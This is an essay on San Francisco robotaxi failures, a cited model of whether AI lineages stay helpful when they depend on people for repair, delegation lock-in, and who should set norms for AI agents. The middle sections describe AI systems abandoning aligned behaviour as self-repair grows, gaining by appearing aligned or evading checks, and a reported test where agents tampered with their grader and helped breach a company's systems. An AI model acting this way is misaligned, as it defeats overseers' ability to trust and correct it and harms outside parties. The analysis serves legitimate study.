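The two incidents therefore don't support the same conclusion. In December, Waymo itself said that a safeguard dated from when it had fewer cars. In July, the trouble began with crowds and heavy traffic, and an outdated procedure is only one possible cause. The city's transit agency apologised for its own failures that night, so the cars weren't the only problem. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Uber blamed Waymo in a letter to the city, but Uber is a competitor.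 In both incidents, many cars met the same difficulty in the same place and stopped.

San Francisco has asked California to require more of operators as their fleets grow. Each operator would need an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, and would have to test it with public agencies on request and update it as necessary when its fleet or service area grew. In the staffing example, keeping the small fleet's ratio of staff to cars would give the large fleet 64 people instead of 27, and the number of cars waiting for help would fall from 53 to 16. The mayor also wants operators to prove in tests that they can handle a major event before they operate at one. The tests would have to include the whole fleet, because a trial with only a few cars would have plenty of staff to help them.

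### When AI systems depend on people for repairs

The stranded cars needed people to get them moving. In a November 2026 paper on the coevolution of humans and AI, Lo and Zhao ask whether depending on people in this way could make AI systems more helpful to them in the long run.

Lo and Zhao group AI systems into lineages, such as the copies of one model family. In each cycle of training and deployment, a copy either uses a fraction c of its resources to provide a service to people or uses all of its resources to produce more copies. They call the first behaviour aligned and the second self-directed. Each cycle also has a probability p of a failure that affects the whole lineage, such as a fault in shared infrastructure. People then restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. Lineages that end up with more copies become more common, and the model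 doesn't assume that AI systems plan any of this.

Helping people gives a lineage an advantage only if they favour that lineage in particular when they decide what to restore after a failure. If its services make people richer and they spend more on AI of every kind, its competitors gain as much without giving up any growth. Being favoured helps only after a failure, but it can outweigh slower growth in every normal cycle because growth compounds. For example, a lineage that grows by half in each of nineteen cycles still ends with nothing if it loses everything in the twentieth.

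Let k be a lineage's capacity to restore itself divided by people's capacity to restore it. If people are more likely to restore aligned copies and give no other rewards, the lineage grows fastest when the aligned fraction of its behaviour is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + k)/(2s − 1).

The best fraction is zero if the formula gives a negative number, and one if it gives a number above one. The table shows the results for a 5% chance of failure and a cost of 10%.

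| Accuracy of human targeting (s) | No self-repair (k = 0) | k = 0.2 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 31% | 2.5% |
| 95% | 45% | 24% | 0% |
| 80% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the model, aligned behaviour disappears if people identify helpful copies less than about 74% of the time, even when AI can't repair itself at all. It also disappears if AI's capacity for self-repair exceeds about 53% of people's capacity for repair, however good people's judgement is. A lineage can pass the 53% threshold by investing in self-repair. Once self-repair gives more protection per unit of resources than helping people does, the fastest-growing lineages stop helping completely.

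Growth in numbers can have the same effect if people have only a fixed amount of help to give. Suppose that people target their help with 95% accuracy and that k starts at 0.05, so that 39% of behaviour is aligned. If the AI population grows fourfold, each copy gets a quarter as much human help, k rises to 0.2 and the aligned fraction falls to 24%. The aligned fraction reaches zero when the population is about eight and a half times its original size. The loss is permanent if AI can keep growing without human help. Otherwise, failures keep reducing the AI population, and aligned behaviour may return.

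Elsewhere in the paper, Lo and Zhao assume the opposite, that a growing AI population doesn't dilute human help, because one software patch can repair every copy. Which assumption fits depends on the failure. Waymo could send its new instructions for power cuts to the whole fleet, but people had to fetch more than 60 cars one at a time. Growth therefore most threatens this kind of human influence when each copy needs somebody's time, hardware or money.

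### How far to trust the model

Even when some aligned behaviour persists, there may be too little of it for people to survive. About half of AI behaviour has to be aligned for people to survive alongside a fast-growing AI population, if aligned copies do people as much good as self-directed ones do harm and the human population would barely grow without AI. No figure in the table is above a half. But Lo and Zhao prove that AI can't drive the human population to zero if it can't restore itself at all, because it would collapse as its human helpers became fewer.

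People may also stop checking which systems help them. Checking takes effort, and if everybody shares the benefits, each person does better by leaving it to others, as in the public goods game. In the model, people who check then die out. This result is one of the model's less realistic parts, because its people inherit the habit of checking or not checking and cannot tax themselves to pay an inspector.

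The most important assumption here is that copies in a lineage act independently, so some can help people while others don't. If all copies act alike, the lineage can't hedge by mixing the two. With the same 5% and 10% and no self-repair, its best strategy is then to always help if human accuracy is above about 88%, and never help if it is below. At 95% accuracy, correlated behaviour would allow full alignment instead of 45% alignment, but a modest loss of accuracy could remove all of it.

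The model also applies only if people restore systems because those systems have been helpful. In practice, a company restores its own product because customers pay for it, and San Francisco's firefighters moved stalled cars because the cars were in the way. Help of that kind gives no advantage to systems that benefit people more. Selection through failures would also be slow. With a 5% chance of failure per cycle, and cycles of three months to a year, a lineage would have one such failure every five to twenty years on average. Developers redesign their AI systems far more often than that, so for now their decisions probably matter more than this selection.

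Developers and governments can also penalise systems they judge to be self-directed, but a penalty that is too weak changes nothing. If the penalty is very strong and the checks are imperfect, systems gain more by appearing aligned or evading the checks. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them helped break into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case shows that hundreds of agents can join in the same misconduct, but it doesn't test Lo and Zhao's theory of selection.

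The paper gives a clear reason not to expect AI to stay helpful just because it needs people now. It is much weaker as a forecast, because the outcome depends heavily on p, c, s and k, and nobody has measured any of them for real AI systems.

### Why it can be hard to go back

People also lose influence if they can no longer do without AI agents. After the fireworks, some San Francisco residents wanted Waymo cars off the streets during big events. Smith replied that this could work for a short time but not permanently, because a janitor still has to get home at night and an emergency room technician has to reach the hospital (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

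The disruption from switching a fleet off rises faster than the fleet's share. If robotaxis that provide a fraction α of rides stop running, human drivers have to provide 1/(1 − α) times as many rides as before to replace them. That is 18% more at a share of 15%, twice as many at 50%, and five times as many at 80%. By then, many of the drivers may have found other work. Smith notes that an advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation recommended in 2024 that planners examine how the loss of skills or labour could affect evacuations.

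A new convention can trap people even if the old one remains possible. At the junction, the new convention was worth 2 points and the old one 1. Suppose everybody has switched, and the new convention's value then falls to 0.8, perhaps because the company that runs it starts charging a fee. Everyone would be better off with the old convention, but a person who returned to it alone would score nothing. Going back is better only if more than 44% of people do it together.

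Another risk is that people delegate to AI systems without checking the output. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models how people decide whether to verify it. Accepting the output unchecked may suit each person, but if everyone does so, the standards they all rely on decline. Hila treats this as a prisoner's dilemma and calls the result sociotechnical lock-in.

Suppose ten colleagues each use AI to write one entry in a shared handbook. Checking an entry takes 2 points of effort from its writer and makes the handbook more reliable, which is worth half a point to each of the ten. A writer therefore loses 1.5 points by checking, yet each colleague would be 3 points better off if everybody checked than if nobody did. A larger AI share makes this problem worse if more entries then need checking, and people who have stopped checking may also get worse at spotting mistakes.

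This kind of lock-in needn't be permanent. Hila describes equilibria as locally stable states that can shift when conditions change, such as when a user sees too many errors and stops trusting a system. Communication and institutional rules can also help. The handbook's editor could refuse entries that nobody had checked, which would give each writer a reason to check. Such a rule is easiest to introduce while enough people still know how to do the work themselves.

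### The case for letting AI agents lead

It matters who chooses a new norm, because people may find it hard to reverse. The strongest reason to let AI agents lead is that some better ways of acting place very little burden on other people. For example, a car that keeps a steady speed in a traffic jam requires nothing of the drivers behind it, so its designer has little reason to wait until most cars are automated.

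AI agents could also get people out of conventions that nobody would choose today. A company with a large fleet may be able to bear the early losses from switching first, while an individual driver has no reason to accept them. People didn't vote for most of their existing habits either, so a convention's human origin doesn't show that anybody consented to it.

Some human norms are also unjust or illegal. If landlords in a city tend to ignore applicants with foreign names, an agent that copies landlords will ignore them too, and more consistently than any landlord. The agent should treat these applicants fairly even if no one else does. The AI share doesn't matter here, because the applicants' claim to fair treatment doesn't depend on how many others respect it.

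### The case against

The main objection is that people may lose out from a change they never agreed to. While a fleet leads the switch at the junction, the humans lose points too, and Centola and colleagues' experiment suggests that a committed minority can sometimes get everyone else to switch. Most people might therefore end up following a norm they would have rejected in a vote. Their compliance wouldn't show that they approved, because once others had switched, refusing to do so would leave them worse off.

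Human habits also arise without a vote, but thousands of people contribute to a habit and can change it bit by bit. A company can set a rule for all its agents in one update, and may profit from it. Hila draws on the political theorist Langdon Winner, who described how people adjust their aims to suit the technology available. For instance, a city might redesign its junctions to suit one company's cars, then regard the result as progress because those cars work well there.

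Outsiders need information to judge whether a company's rule is a good one. Waymo withheld data on how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic during the power cut, and claimed confidentiality for its detailed reports to the state regulator. City officials therefore couldn't see where the cars had stopped or which emergency routes they had affected. An operator has a weak case for setting norms for other people if it won't share evidence of how those norms work.

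Variety in the norms that agents follow also makes mistakes easier to notice and correct. Suppose any new norm has a 10% chance of turning out badly. If every agent follows the same one, there is a 10% chance that everybody suffers at once. If ten cities each try a different norm, with independent risks, there is a 65% chance that at least one goes wrong, but almost no chance that they all do. The expected number of people harmed is the same in both cases, but the cities can compare results, and those that chose badly can copy those that chose well. With a single norm, people might not notice a mistake, because they would have nothing to compare it with.

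This objection is weaker where differences themselves are dangerous. For example, ten rules for who goes first, all in use at the same junction, would be worse than one mediocre rule. Trying different norms in separate places keeps most of the benefit of variety without mixing them on the same road.

These arguments reach different conclusions because they concern different kinds of norm. A developer can reasonably lead where others needn't adapt, or where the law or basic fairness already requires the better behaviour. Where a new norm works only if other people change too, those people, or a body that answers to them, should decide, because the developer has a financial interest in the outcome and isn't well placed to speak for them. This applies whatever the AI share is. A fleet with 90% of the traffic could impose its convention more easily than one with 10%, but the remaining drivers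 would have just as much right to a say.

### Who decides at present

On American roads, it isn't always clear which public body should have that say. The federal government has traditionally set vehicle safety standards, while states license drivers and local governments regulate road use. A self-driving car is both vehicle and driver, and Axios' *Future of Mobility* describes how these roles have blurred. San Francisco's mayor has little power to set standards for self-driving cars in his own city, because two state agencies regulate them.

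Most of the recent proposals concern emergencies rather than everyday norms. In a July 2026 letter, the head of the federal road safety agency told developers that driverless cars showed a clear pattern of interfering with emergency crews, and asked them to propose solutions. The letter was not a formal order. Later that month, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, driving through crime scenes or backing up junctions (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). Chang reports that a United Nations body issued global rules in June covering safety management, testing and continuous monitoring.

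A proposal from SFCTA comes closer to dealing with a rising AI share, because regulators would grant permits in steps that depend on performance instead of approving once a driverless car service that may later be many times larger. Each step could include an emergency rehearsal at the new scale, a check on whether people outside the cars were worse off, and a way to return to the previous step. Regulators could apply the same idea to agents that set prices or trade shares, although an online service can grow much faster than a fleet of cars.

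Permits also give public bodies leverage they may not have later. San Francisco's agencies say companies cooperate best when a permit decision is pending. Waymo was waiting for such a decision on 4 July. It had applied in January to carry passengers in more parts of California and in a new type of vehicle, and the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved its updated passenger safety plan on 14 August.
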